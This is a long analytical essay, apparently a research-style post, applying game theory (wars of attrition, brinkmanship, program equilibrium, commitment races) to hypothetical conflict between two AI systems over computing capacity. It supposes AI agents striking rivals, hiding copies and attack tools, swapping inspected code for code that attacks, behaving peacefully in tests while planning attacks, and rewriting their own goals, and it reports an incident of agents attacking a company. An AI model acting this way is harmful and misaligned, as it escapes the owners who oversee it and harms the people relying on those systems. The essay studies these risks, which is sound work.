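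One of his historical examples is the price war between New York and New Jersey steamboat lines from 1824 to 1826. The Union Line, which Cornelius Vanderbilt ran, at one point charged passengers nothing and gave them a free dinner. Its poorer competitor, the Exchange Line, collapsed.

The theorem requires that, for two firms, one firm's best chance of winning, multiplied by what a sole survivor would earn, exceed half of what the two could earn together. If a sole survivor would earn 100 per round and A and B could also earn 100 together, the best chance must be above 0.5. If they could earn 150 together, it must be above 0.75. If they could earn 200 together, no chance is high enough. Wiseman's example of this last case is two shops at opposite ends of a street, where customers dislike walking and each shop earns as much from its own half as it would without a rival. Two AI systems may be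 in a similar position if they do different work, or if each owns hardware that only it can use well.

Newcomers can also restore cooperation, which is surprising because they usually undermine cartels. In Wiseman's model, a newcomer might risk a price war against one firm but not against several acting together, so each firm has a reason to keep its rivals in business. Suppose A and B together deter every newcomer, but A alone would face a 20 per cent chance of losing everything to one before each further round. With r at 0.9, the strike in the example is then worth about 214 − k to A, while peace is worth 500, so A holds back even if k is zero. This could matter for AI systems if developers keep releasing new ones that might compete for the same capacity. However, a newcomer gives A and B a common interest only if they can resist it better together.

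Less patient rivals may still be able to keep the peace if they divide the gains flexibly. In one of Wiseman's examples, two firms can't cooperate if they always share profits equally, but they can if the stronger one gets 90 per cent whenever their strengths differ.

### When the loser comes back

Defeat doesn't always eliminate a rival. In the 1880s, American courts relieved bankrupt railways of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices to win business, so a price war couldn't remove a competitor. Baliga and Sjöström list the assumption that war ends the game as one of the simplifications in their survey. Dropping that assumption can reverse the effect of a long future on whether rivals fight.

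Suppose that in the strike example the loser restores itself from a backup after three rounds and both sides return to 50 each. The attacker now expects to gain 10 per round for only three rounds. A cost of 30 deters it however long the future is, and with r at 0.9 a cost of about 27 is enough.

Caro-Burnett and colleagues compare permanent and temporary elimination in a fuller model. In each period, two states choose how much to arm, see each other's forces, and then either divide a resource or fight over it. Fighting destroys part of the resource, and the winner sometimes gets a chance to eliminate the loser at an extra cost. The model assumes that diplomacy always keeps the states out of an equilibrium when another would be better for both.

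If elimination is permanent, greater patience makes disarmed peace harder to sustain, and extremely patient states can't avoid a heavily armed war. They may cooperate while neither can eliminate the other, but they fight once elimination becomes possible, and the survivor then lives in peace forever. If elimination is temporary, states can go through cycles of peace, rearmament, war and recovery, and some cooperation can last even between patient states. These results come from a working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed. In its model, states also see each other's forces before deciding whether to fight, which may not be true of programs that can hide copies and attack tools.

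### The cost of staying armed

Concern for the future can also lead to war, even without a surprise attack or changing odds. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) argued in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* that two sides may fight even though both would gain in the short run by settling. This can happen if doing better than an opponent today makes it easier to do better tomorrow, because a settlement shares out what is available now but gives up the chance of a permanent advantage.

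A permanent advantage for A is a permanent disadvantage for B, so it can't by itself make fighting better for both. For that, victory must also end some continuing loss under peace, such as the spending on defences that Powell noted, which adds up over a long future. Suppose A and B divide 100 units of capacity per round 60 to 40, but each has to spend 5 units per round on defences while its rival survives. Peace leaves them 55 and 35 per round. War takes 10 units from each side once, after which the winner gets all 100 units per round and needs no defences.

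With r at 0.9, peace is worth 550 to A and 350 to B, and war is worth 590 and 390. Both prefer to fight, even though they agree about the odds and divide the capacity in exact proportion to their strength. No other division would help, because peace leaves them 900 in total and war leaves them 980. War gives the higher total whenever r is above one half. At r = 0.9, war would still be better even if each system's defences used only slightly more than 1 unit per round.

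An agreement to limit arms would save the same money without a war. Fearon (2018) showed in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* that rivals can limit their arms only up to a point, which he called the war constraint, because each must keep enough to deter an attack. Arming also creates a feedback loop. The more A spends on deterrence, the less peace is worth to A, so B needs larger forces to deter A, which makes peace worth less to B. The cost of a defence therefore matters as much as its strength. A system that could protect itself with one good backup would have less to gain from ending the rivalry than one that needed constant monitoring.

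Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to these incentives. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas studied rivals who could not make enforceable agreements about arms and whose future positions depended on whether they fought or settled. Subjects were more likely to choose destructive conflict as the future became more important, as the theory predicts. Because the experiment created these incentives in a laboratory, it provides little evidence of how common they are between real rivals.

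### Coexistence without an agreement

Two armed rivals may also coexist without promising each other anything. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) defined anarchy as a situation where participants can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. He argued that anarchy can be orderly, with each side balancing using what it has against fighting to keep it or get more. In a book chapter with the same title, Hirshleifer (2009) gives as examples gang warfare in Chicago during Prohibition, miners defending their claims in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals fighting over females.

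Whether such a system lasts depends partly on how much superior force raises the chance of victory. Economists describe this with a contest success function. In its most common form, if A has forces F and B has forces G, A wins with probability Fᵐ / (Fᵐ + Gᵐ), where m is the decisiveness parameter. If A has 60 and B has 40, A wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 0.5, 60 per cent when m is 1 and 77 per cent when m is 3. In a continuing struggle over a resource, the same formula can describe A's share instead of its chance of winning.

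Hirshleifer found that anarchy can last only if decisiveness is low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and only if each side's income stays above what it needs to survive.

A simple calculation shows why decisiveness matters. Suppose each system always puts the same fraction of its capacity into fighting, and each contest divides all the capacity according to the formula. A starts with forces of 60 and B with 40:

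| Decisiveness | A's share after one contest | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 77% | 97% | over 99% |

In this simplified version, the dividing line is 1. A lead shrinks and both systems survive below that value, but above it each gain leads to a larger one, and the weaker system soon has almost nothing.

The survival condition matters even between equals, because they can ruin themselves by arming. If A and B each choose the forces that maximise their own share of the 100 units, minus what they spend, each spends 25 times m, the decisiveness. When m is 0.5, each spends 12.5 and keeps 37.5, and when m is 1, each spends 25 and keeps 25. A system that needs 30 units to run its task survives only in the first case.

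According to Hirshleifer, when anarchy breaks down it may give way to a more organised system, such as a hierarchy, or to what he calls "amorphy", in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them. Fish in the open sea, for example, eat what they find and don't guard territory. Two agents that use spare processor time on a large network in short bursts might likewise have little reason to fight over it.

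Low decisiveness makes a surprise strike less valuable, but it may not deter patient rivals. Suppose A and B have equal forces, and surprise doubles the attacker's effective strength. The attacker then wins 59 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 0.5, 67 per cent when it is 1 and 89 per cent when it is 3. Suppose also that victory is permanent, peace gives each side 50 per round and r is 0.9. To deter an attack, the losses from launching a strike, whether or not it succeeds, must then be at least 86, 167 or 389 respectively. Even when neither side is gradually winning, one may still try to eliminate the other if a single strike can settle the conflict permanently.

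## Once escalation has begun, what stops it?

A and B may fight for hours rather than in a single strike, each overloading the other's machines and taking steady losses until one gives up. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Biologists first used the model to study fights between animals, and economists later applied it to lobbying and to industries with too many firms.

### Waiting for the other side to quit

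Suppose the first system to quit gets nothing, the other gets all 100 units, and each loses 10 units for every hour that both continue. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, derives an equilibrium in which both fight and neither can predict when the other will stop. A is willing to quit at any moment only if the expected gain from staying a little longer equals the loss. A loses 1 unit by staying six more minutes, and its expected gain is also 1 unit if B has a 1 per cent chance of quitting in that time, a rate of 0.1 an hour. The same reasoning applies to B, so each side quits at a rate of 0.1 an hour.

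Either side may quit, so the fight ends at a rate of 0.2 an hour and lasts five hours on average. The two systems together lose 20 units an hour, so the average fight uses up 100 units, the whole value of the prize, and each side's expected payoff is zero. About one fight in seven lasts more than ten hours, and in those fights each side loses more than the prize was worth.

Mounting losses don't bring the conflict closer to ending. A can't recover what it has already lost by staying or by quitting, so after nine hours it faces the same choice as at the start.

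There are also equilibria without any fighting, in which one side quits at once because it expects the other never to quit. The model doesn't determine which side quits. It can also produce odd results when the stakes differ. If the capacity is worth 100 to A but only 50 to B, and both fight, A quits at twice the rate B does and loses two times in three. B has less to gain, so it will stay only if A is more likely to quit. Levin thinks it may be more realistic for the side with less at stake to drop out immediately.

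A known limit on resources can end the fight before it starts. Suppose both systems know that B will run out of resources after six hours and A will not. A has no reason to quit just before the six hours are up, so B would gain nothing by fighting through the last stretch. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier stretch, so B does best to quit at the beginning.

The opposite case is a system that never quits, perhaps because its instructions don't allow it. Levin shows that even a small chance of this on each side leaves only one equilibrium. Suppose the stakes are equal, and the chance is 10 per cent for A and 5 per cent for B. B then quits at once half the time. Otherwise the two fight on as before for up to 23 hours, after which only a system that never quits is still there. In 0.5 per cent of cases neither system ever quits, and the fight never ends. With equal stakes, how often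 B quits at once depends only on the ratio of the two chances, so 1 per cent for A and 0.1 per cent for B would make B quit at once nine times in ten. An owner can therefore gain if rivals suspect that its agent may never give up, but if both owners build such agents, the fight never ends.

### The dollar auction

Shubik (1971), in *The Dollar Auction game*, turned this kind of contest into a party game. An auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) gives an example in which one player has bid 95 cents and the other a dollar. If the first player quits, it loses 95 cents. If it bids $1.05 and wins, it loses only 5 cents. So it raises its bid, which puts the other player in the same position. Shubik wrote that total payments of three to five dollars were not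 uncommon.

Escalation in a dollar auction can continue even when players ignore their earlier bids, so it does not require the sunk-cost fallacy (continuing because one has already paid), which people often use to explain it. With bids rising in steps of 5 cents, overtaking the leader costs the trailing player another 10 cents. The player breaks even on that raise, on average, if the rival has a 10 per cent chance of giving up. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, show that two players who each raise with a probability of 90 per cent are in equilibrium. They also prove that no equilibrium brings in more than a dollar on average, contrary to Shubik's conjecture about rational bidding.

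However, the game has a range of equilibria, in which the auctioneer's average takings run from 5 cents to a dollar. At the lower end, nobody challenges the first bid, because any challenger would expect a costly duel. Ødegaard and Zheng therefore suggest that the observed escalation may reflect a failure to coordinate, and not necessarily irrationality. If Shubik's recollection was right, this can be only part of the explanation. Once two players have started a duel in the 90 per cent equilibrium, total payments reach three dollars only about one time in twenty. Players who often pay that much must either be misjudging each other or care about what they have already spent. Shubik's evidence came from parties, where he recommended playing "when spirits are high".

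*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) used a classic test from business psychology to see whether OpenAI's model o4-mini would keep investing in a failing choice. Acting as an executive, the model put $10 million into one of two divisions, was told how that division had done, and then divided another $20 million between the two. People tend to invest more in a failing division when they chose it themselves, but o4-mini gave its original choice less after bad results, an average of $4.7 million compared with $14.4 million after good ones.

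Adding a second copy of the model changed the result. When two copies discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2 per cent of trials, compared with 46.2 per cent when one copy decided and the other only advised. In another version, the prompt gave the model a career, a reputation and stock options tied to the failing division, and the model put 69 per cent of the money into that division. The experiment is weak evidence about rivals because it used only one model, which is now old, and the two copies were working together. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) found no published study that compared language models with people in all-pay auctions, which include the dollar auction.

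### Raising a shared risk

In brinkmanship, each side raises the risk of a disaster that would hit both, whereas the losses in a war of attrition are certain. Schelling developed the idea to explain how a government can use nuclear weapons to put pressure on a rival when a nuclear war would destroy both sides. The government cannot credibly threaten to start such a war deliberately, but it can credibly take a step that might get out of hand. Schelling called this a threat "that leaves something to chance".

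Suppose A and B share a storage system, and each is attacking the other's processes in ways that might corrupt all the data. The side that holds out gets 100, the side that yields keeps 40, and corruption would leave each with −200. If A were sure that B would eventually yield, it would accept up to a 20 per cent total risk of corruption, because at that risk holding out is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40, the same as yielding. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) calls this maximum a side's resolve. Resolve is higher when winning is worth more and lower when the disaster would be worse.

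A doesn't know in advance when B will yield, so it has to decide at each step whether to hold firm or yield. When the next step carries a 5 per cent risk of corruption, A does better to hold firm if the chance that B will yield first is above one in six, and to yield if the chance is lower.

Powell argues that a crisis requires each side to be uncertain of the other's resolve. Suppose A will accept up to a 20 per cent risk of disaster and B will accept up to 10 per cent. If both know this, B yields before there is any risk, because A can always push the risk beyond what B will accept. The two escalate only if each thinks it is probably the more resolute. The crisis stops when one side finds the next step too dangerous, or when the disaster happens.

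A side can engage in brinkmanship without being reckless, because it may hate every step and still find yielding worse. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's study of the Cuban missile crisis, which found that leading officials thought nuclear war could start without anyone deciding to start it, and that they accepted some of that risk.

Protecting one side from the shared disaster can make such a crisis more dangerous. If A kept a partial backup of the shared data, so that corruption would leave it with −100 instead of −200, its resolve would rise from 20 to 30 per cent. Powell similarly concludes that missile defence, unless extremely effective, would probably raise the risk of a nuclear strike on the United States, because the American government would press harder in a crisis. Alarms and hardened bases that reduce the fear of surprise attack don't have this drawback if they protect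 a side's ability to respond without reducing the harm it would suffer in the shared disaster.

Relative strength plays almost no part in this account. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) adds a trade-off in which a challenger that uses more force also creates more risk. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) treats brinkmanship as only one of four models of a crisis, each suited to different circumstances.

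It is unclear where the element of chance would come from in a conflict between two AI systems. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* argues that among people it can come from emotion and from events outside anyone's control. In software, it could come from bugs, interactions between programs nobody has tested together, or random variation in a language model's choices. A system could also set the risk exactly by using a random number to decide whether to wipe the shared disk. If it could bind itself to carry out a threat with certainty, it wouldn't need chance.

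### What fighting reveals

Hidden information can start a fight, and the fight may then reveal that information. In a war of attrition where each side knows only its own value for the prize, Levin finds an equilibrium in which the sides that value it least quit first. Suppose each system's value for the capacity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each again loses 10 per hour of fighting. A system that values the capacity at 50 quits after about 1.9 hours, and one that values it at 90 quits after about 14. If B is still fighting after two hours, A can infer that B values the capacity at more than 50.

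This sorting makes the contest much less wasteful. The average fight lasts one hour and forty minutes and uses up 33 units between the two sides, half of what the prize is worth to the average winner. When both sides know that the prize is worth 100 to each, the fight uses up its full value. But sorting isn't certain. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, show that this kind of contest generally has a continuum of equilibria, some of which may differ in how aggressive each side is.

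Fighting can also lead to a settlement in which neither side gives up everything. The political scientists Branislav Slantchev and Robert Powell each modelled wars in which the sides keep making offers while they fight. Each side learns from the offers the other makes and refuses, and from the results of battles. Slantchev stressed that a side can bluff in negotiations but can't fake a victory. Once their expectations are close enough, the sides have little left to learn from fighting, and they settle.

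Suppose B is either strong, with a 0.4 chance of winning a full war, or weak, with a 0.2 chance, and A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B is weak. A's best final offer is then 10, which a strong B refuses. Now suppose they fight skirmishes first, and B's chance of winning each one is the same as its chance of winning the war. If B wins the first, A's estimate of the chance that B is weak falls to 54 per cent. If B also wins the second, it falls to 37 per cent. A's best offer is then 30, which even a strong B accepts.

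The skirmishes helped because they were small and left both sides able to bargain. If the first attack locks B out of its own machines, A learns how strong B was only when there is nothing left to settle. Large battles can also make a settlement harder even if they don't end the war, because each one shifts the odds, and the side that is ahead may prefer to fight on until it wins. Agastya and McAfee's *Continuing Wars of Attrition* (2006) models a war that a side can win only by winning a series of battles. It finds one kind of equilibrium in which the two sides fight to the end and another in which they stop fighting.

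### Retaliation after a first strike

If an early strike can decide the fight, the best hope of stopping it is to make attacking worth less than holding back. Suppose A and B hold 50 units each, and a surprise strike uses up 10 units but gives A a 0.9 chance of taking all 100. The strike is worth 80 to A, more than the 50 it already has, so A attacks. Now suppose B can still destroy 50 units' worth of what A values, however the strike turns out. The strike is then worth only 30, so A leaves B alone.

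B's retaliation doesn't have to be certain to deter A. If its probability is π, the strike is worth 80 − 50π to A, so A holds back as long as π is above 0.6. That threshold can be hard to reach because B's means of retaliation must survive the strike, B must find out who attacked it, and B must be willing to respond. If these conditions are independent and have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, π is about 0.58 and A attacks. Raising the probability of survival to 0.95 increases π to about 0.61, which is enough to deter A.

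Being software can help an AI system survive an attack and retaliate, since its copies and stored attack tools can be in many places. Identifying the attacker may be the weakest point in retaliation. An attacker can work through someone else's machines, and two copies of the same model may leave similar traces. A third system could even attack B while posing as A, so that B retaliates against A.

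A long-standing problem in deterrence theory is whether B would be willing to retaliate. Once A has taken the capacity, B gains nothing by destroying A's property, and if retaliation would use up any of B's remaining capacity, a B that cares only about capacity won't do it. Clifton notes that in a one-off encounter between rational agents, a target that understands this will ignore the threat. He also explains why threats may still work. An agent that expects more encounters can build a reputation for carrying out its threats, and people often punish unfair treatment even when doing so harms them, a habit that AI systems might acquire through training. The lecture *Credible Commitments* adds that a side can make its threat believable by limiting its own options.

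A threat large enough to prevent elimination may not prevent smaller attacks. If A takes over one of B's machines, B may not want to start a ruinous exchange over it. According to *Threading the Needle* (2025), conventional force can coerce a nuclear rival if the challenger has strong nuclear forces for retaliation and a limited option that stays below certain escalation thresholds. Rivals that can't eliminate each other may therefore keep raiding each other, and any raid may escalate. In the model of *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, the danger of accidental nuclear escalation may require states to spend either more or less on conventional forces, so a bigger defence isn't always the right response.

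### Fighting at machine speed

The best-known case of programs driving each other out of control is the crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The two federal market regulators traced the start of the crash to one large automated sale of stock-index futures in an already volatile market. High-frequency trading programs bought some of these contracts and began trading them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover.

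Paul Scharre, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the US Department of Defense, has warned that military systems could set off a "flash war" in the same way, with each side's system reacting to the other's faster than people could follow. The futures exchange could stop every trader at once, and stock exchanges later cancelled some of the most extreme share trades. In a war, nobody has the power to pause both sides or undo the destruction of a server. If two agents run on one company's machines, however, the company can cut off both, much as the exchange could stop the traders.

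Calculations with the war of attrition suggest that faster fighting mainly reduces the chance for someone to intervene. Suppose A and B each lose 10 units a second instead of 10 an hour. The average fight then lasts five seconds instead of five hours, but the two sides still lose 100 units between them. An owner who needs ten minutes to notice and intervene could stop about 97 per cent of the slow fights before either side quit, but almost none of the fast ones.

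*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report, describes a military wargame in which human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems. Players signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. The researchers also worried that machines might be worse than people at recognising attempts to de-escalate. One game with imagined weapons can show how such a crisis might unfold but not how likely it is.

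Machines can also negotiate faster. In the war of attrition, where each side's expected payoff is zero, both would prefer almost any division of the prize to fighting on. If A and B agreed on a division within a minute, they would lose a third of a unit between them instead of 100. Some evidence suggests that language models take such opportunities to settle. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents in two competitive games tended to cooperate when they had the opportunity, though the results depended on the prompts and the models. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found that letting agents send messages made war less common. These experiments concern willingness to settle and provide little evidence about whether agents can reach a truce before an attack lands.

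Quick messages won't help if neither side wants to give way first. Levin points out that economists have modeled bargaining as a war of attrition, where each side demands a large share and waits for the other to concede. How long they wait depends on what they lose by waiting and what they stand to gain, and sending offers faster changes neither. Fast offers also don't help much if checking them is slow. If A can disable B in a second but needs an hour to verify that B has withdrawn its attack tools, A has to decide whether to strike long before it knows whether B has complied. Waiting is safe for A only if it would survive a strike by B.

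## Would reading each other's code and making binding commitments prevent war?

When striking first is valuable enough, A and B may fight even though both would prefer a peaceful split, because neither can rely on the other's promise to hold back. Software may be able to solve this problem in a way that governments can't. If A's code determines what A does, and B can read that code, B doesn't have to rely on A's promise.

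### Programs that read each other

John von Neumann observed that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applied this to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose A and B each submit a program that reads the other's program and then chooses between attack and restraint. Both submit the same program, which chooses restraint if the other program is identical to itself and attacks otherwise.

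The two texts match, so both programs hold back and each side gets −1. If A submitted anything else, B's program would attack and A would get −2 at best. Neither side can gain by changing its program, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. If the programs couldn't read each other's code, mutual attack would be the only equilibrium of a single round.

The same program solves the first-strike problem, even at a first-strike advantage of 0.15. If A submits a program that attacks, B's program detects the mismatch and attacks at the same moment. A then loses the benefit of surprise and expects 50 instead of 65. The same applies to B, which restores the full original bargaining range. Retaliation in a repeated game works only if the victim survives to carry it out, but here it happens at the same time as the attack, so it can deter even an attempt at elimination.

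Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if the others tried to punish it. The folk theorem gives a similar range of outcomes for patient players who meet repeatedly, but here a single encounter is enough. Peace is only one of the possible outcomes, because if B's program always attacks, A can do no better than submit one that always attacks too.

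Requiring an exact match is also fragile. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding an irrelevant comment to one of the files makes the programs attack each other. The two sides must also agree on one text beforehand. If A's program specifies a 65–35 split and B's specifies 55–45, the texts differ and the two sides fight, although both wrote their programs to keep the peace.

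### Proof instead of an exact match

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program, FairBot, that can make peace with rivals whose code differs from its own. FairBot holds back if it can prove, within a formal system of arithmetic, that its rival will hold back against it, and attacks otherwise. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, no rival can attack FairBot while FairBot holds back.

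Two FairBots hold back when they meet, though this is less obvious because each is looking for a proof about a program that is looking for a proof about it. The result follows from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic, which says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Take the statement "both programs hold back". If a proof of it existed, each FairBot would find that proof and hold back, which would make the statement true. The system can prove that this would happen, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove the statement. Both FairBots find that proof and hold back.

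This works even if the two programs use different programming languages, and even if the length of proofs is limited, as long as the limit is high enough. Simulating the rival is simpler, but two programs that simulate each other can go on forever. They can avoid this if each sometimes holds back at random without running a simulation. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that such programs can't sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

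Barasz and colleagues criticized FairBot for holding back even against a program that never attacks anyone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that gives it −1 when it could have had 0. Their improved version, PrudentBot, holds back only if it can prove both that its rival will hold back against it and that the rival would attack a program that always attacks. It makes peace with FairBot and with copies of itself, but it attacks unconditional pacifists. A system is therefore safe from such a rival only if it is provably willing to fight back.

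The outcome also depends on what a program does when it finds no proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a contest between two mirror-image programs. The first attacks unless it can prove its rival will hold back, and the second holds back unless it can prove its rival will attack. Their symmetry implies that they choose opposite actions. The first program never holds back against an attacker, so it attacks and the second holds back.

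### Can language models write and read such programs?

Two AI systems reading each other's code would need to understand programs they had not seen before. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) reports a test of this ability using 239 programs written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Language models had to predict from the code whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

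Whether this is accurate enough depends on the size of the first-strike advantage. Suppose one in eight programs that A judged peaceful would in fact attack. With a 60–40 split and a first-strike advantage of 0.05, A would hold back, because attacking is better only if the chance of being attacked is above 50 per cent. At an advantage of 0.09, that threshold falls to 10 per cent, and A would attack. A hostile rival might also write its program to mislead a reader.

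Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each pair played ten matches, and between matches the agents could study each other's latest code and rewrite their own. Agents told to deceive wrote programs that included feints, but did not score much better than their opponents. The programs analysed each other's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple programs that responded to the rival's earlier moves. This is ordinary retaliation in a repeated game, so the experiment is weak evidence about a single decisive encounter, where reading code would matter most.

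Language models can also help with proofs. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines this took. Nobody had to trust the agents, because Lean checked every theorem. Similarly, one rival system, A, could write a proof that its program will hold back, and the other, B, would only have to check it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) takes a looser approach, using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's strategies. This avoids the need for formal proof but gives up its certainty.

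### Merging and rewriting goals

A and B could also replace themselves with a single successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, which Clifton calls a "value handshake". Suppose the successor runs all 100 units of capacity and devotes 60 to A's goal and 40 to B's. This solves the problem behind preventive war, which is that if A is declining and B is rising, A can't trust B to keep giving it 60 units in later periods. After a merger, there is no separate B to break the promise. A and B also no longer need to defend against each other. If each had been using 5 units per round on defence, merging would free those 10 units.

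A and B would no longer exist as separate systems, but both their goals would survive. The treaty would have to specify precisely how the successor should pursue them, because a successor that simply maximised a weighted sum of the two goals might put all its capacity into whichever was easier to advance. The handover is also risky because a side that gives up its capacity first is exposed to attack until its rival does the same.

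Short of merging, a system can change its own goal to become a better partner or a more formidable opponent. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that this makes sense if the change serves the system's present goal, which usually requires that other powerful systems affect its success and can at least partly observe its goal. Pretending to have a new goal would not bring the same benefit, because rivals respond to what they expect the system to do later, and a system that still has its old goal may stop pretending once it has what it wanted.

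In the hold-up problem, A promises a tough B a better deal if B sends a costly signal, but B won't send it because A would gain 5 units by breaking the promise afterwards. A could solve this by visibly rewriting its goal so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of more than 5 units. B could then believe the promise.

Two systems can also adopt part of each other's goals. Miller and colleagues imagine one system that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. Each rewrites its goal to value both equally. A more powerful system that likes thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Both agree, because under their shared goal the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The first system now voluntarily works against the only thing it originally wanted. It could have protected itself by committing in advance to refuse any later change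 that was bad for its original goal.

A system would usually gain more by pretending to change its goal than by actually changing it, so its rivals have reason to doubt the change. It could even change sincerely after first hiding a program that will later restore the old goal. Once changed, the system would want to remove that program and would have to spend resources searching for it. Miller and colleagues add that self-modification can weaken the effect of reputation, because a system that can make itself trustworthy again whenever it likes loses less by breaking its word today.

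### Is the inspected code the code that runs?

Proofs and rewritten goals are useless if they apply to something other than the system that acts. Clifton's research agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation gives the example of two robots that play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program, but nothing guarantees that the program's output determines which button the robot presses.

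Suppose each side can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its rival but takes whatever action that side chooses. Duclaux and colleagues proved that the pure equilibria (those without random choices) then have exactly the same outcomes as if neither side could read any code. Testing a rival's behaviour from outside has a similar weakness, because a system that can tell a test from a real encounter can behave peacefully in every test and still attack.

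Imperfect inspection may be enough, though. Suppose A and B have agreed to split the capacity 60–40, the first-strike advantage is 0.15, and A secretly swaps in a program that attacks. A gets 65 if B misses the swap and 50 if B catches it in time to attack simultaneously. A does better by keeping the agreement if B would catch the swap at least one time in three. The same threshold applies to B. If the first-strike advantage were 0.3, each side would have to catch two swaps in three. A false alarm would be as dangerous as a missed swap, because it would lead a peaceful side to attack.

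Trained neural networks are much harder to inspect than the programs in these theorems, which are only a few lines long. Two copies of one network could use Tennenholtz's exact-match test, since comparing files doesn't require understanding them. But they would have to compare their instructions and stored data as well as their weights, and two systems with opposing orders would fail that test.

Timing may matter more than any of these limits. Clifton's warning about disclosure applies here too, since AI systems may be able to attack long before they can design successors or rewrite themselves to keep a treaty. An incident in July 2026 fits that order, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duclaux and colleagues cite the reports on it because some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. This shows teamwork, but not an ability to make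 binding commitments to a rival.

### When binding demands collide

A system that can make binding promises can also make binding demands. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, and the damage from a fight would reduce each system's expected payoff by 30, to 20. Each chooses one of two policies without knowing the other's choice. The first is to demand 50 but accept 30 if the rival has bound itself to take 70. The second is to make a binding commitment to fight unless it gets 70.

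| | B demands 50 | B demands 70 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 50 | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| A demands 70 | 70, 30 | 20, 20 |

If A thinks B will demand 70 with probability q, demanding 50 is worth 50 − 20q to A and demanding 70 is worth 70 − 50q. Demanding 70 is better whenever q is below two thirds. If each side thinks the other is equally likely to demand 50 or 70, both demand 70 and they fight.

Neither side in this fight is hiding its strength, and neither doubts that the other will keep its commitment. If A and B had each merely announced a demand for 70, either could still have backed down and taken 30 instead of 20. They fight because their commitments are binding. Miller and colleagues give a starker example, in which two systems must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. Either system would do better against an ordinary opponent if it rewrote its goal so that it would reject any share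 below 80 per cent, but if both do this, both get nothing.

A side that commits first and lets its rival see this gets a payoff of 70. Both sides therefore have reason to hurry, and researchers call the result a commitment race. Suppose each side commits at a random moment within an hour, and news of a commitment takes six minutes to reach the other. The chance that both commit before hearing from each other is 19 per cent. If the race leads both to commit within the first ten minutes, the chance rises to 84 per cent. Each side's expected payoff is then about 25, less than the 30 it would have got by letting its rival commit first. Hurrying also leaves less time to work out what the rival is likely to accept.

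Binding threats carry the same danger. Suppose A threatens to destroy capacity worth 30 to B unless B hands over 10 units, and A would lose 5 by carrying out the threat. If B knows that A can't bind itself, B will ignore the threat. If A can bind itself, making the threat is worthwhile for A when the chance that B complies is above one third. B could protect itself by binding itself never to comply, provided A sees this before making its own commitment. If each binds itself without seeing the other's commitment, A carries out the threat, and B loses 30 and A loses 5. Clifton therefore warns that making commitments more credible could increase the losses from conflict by encouraging more threats.

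A rule for refusing all threats isn't simple to write, either. Miller and colleagues point out that a barista who won't hand over a coffee without payment also makes a demand and withholds something if the customer refuses. A system that rejected every such demand couldn't trade, or make concessions to an enemy when that was better than fighting.

### Committing more carefully

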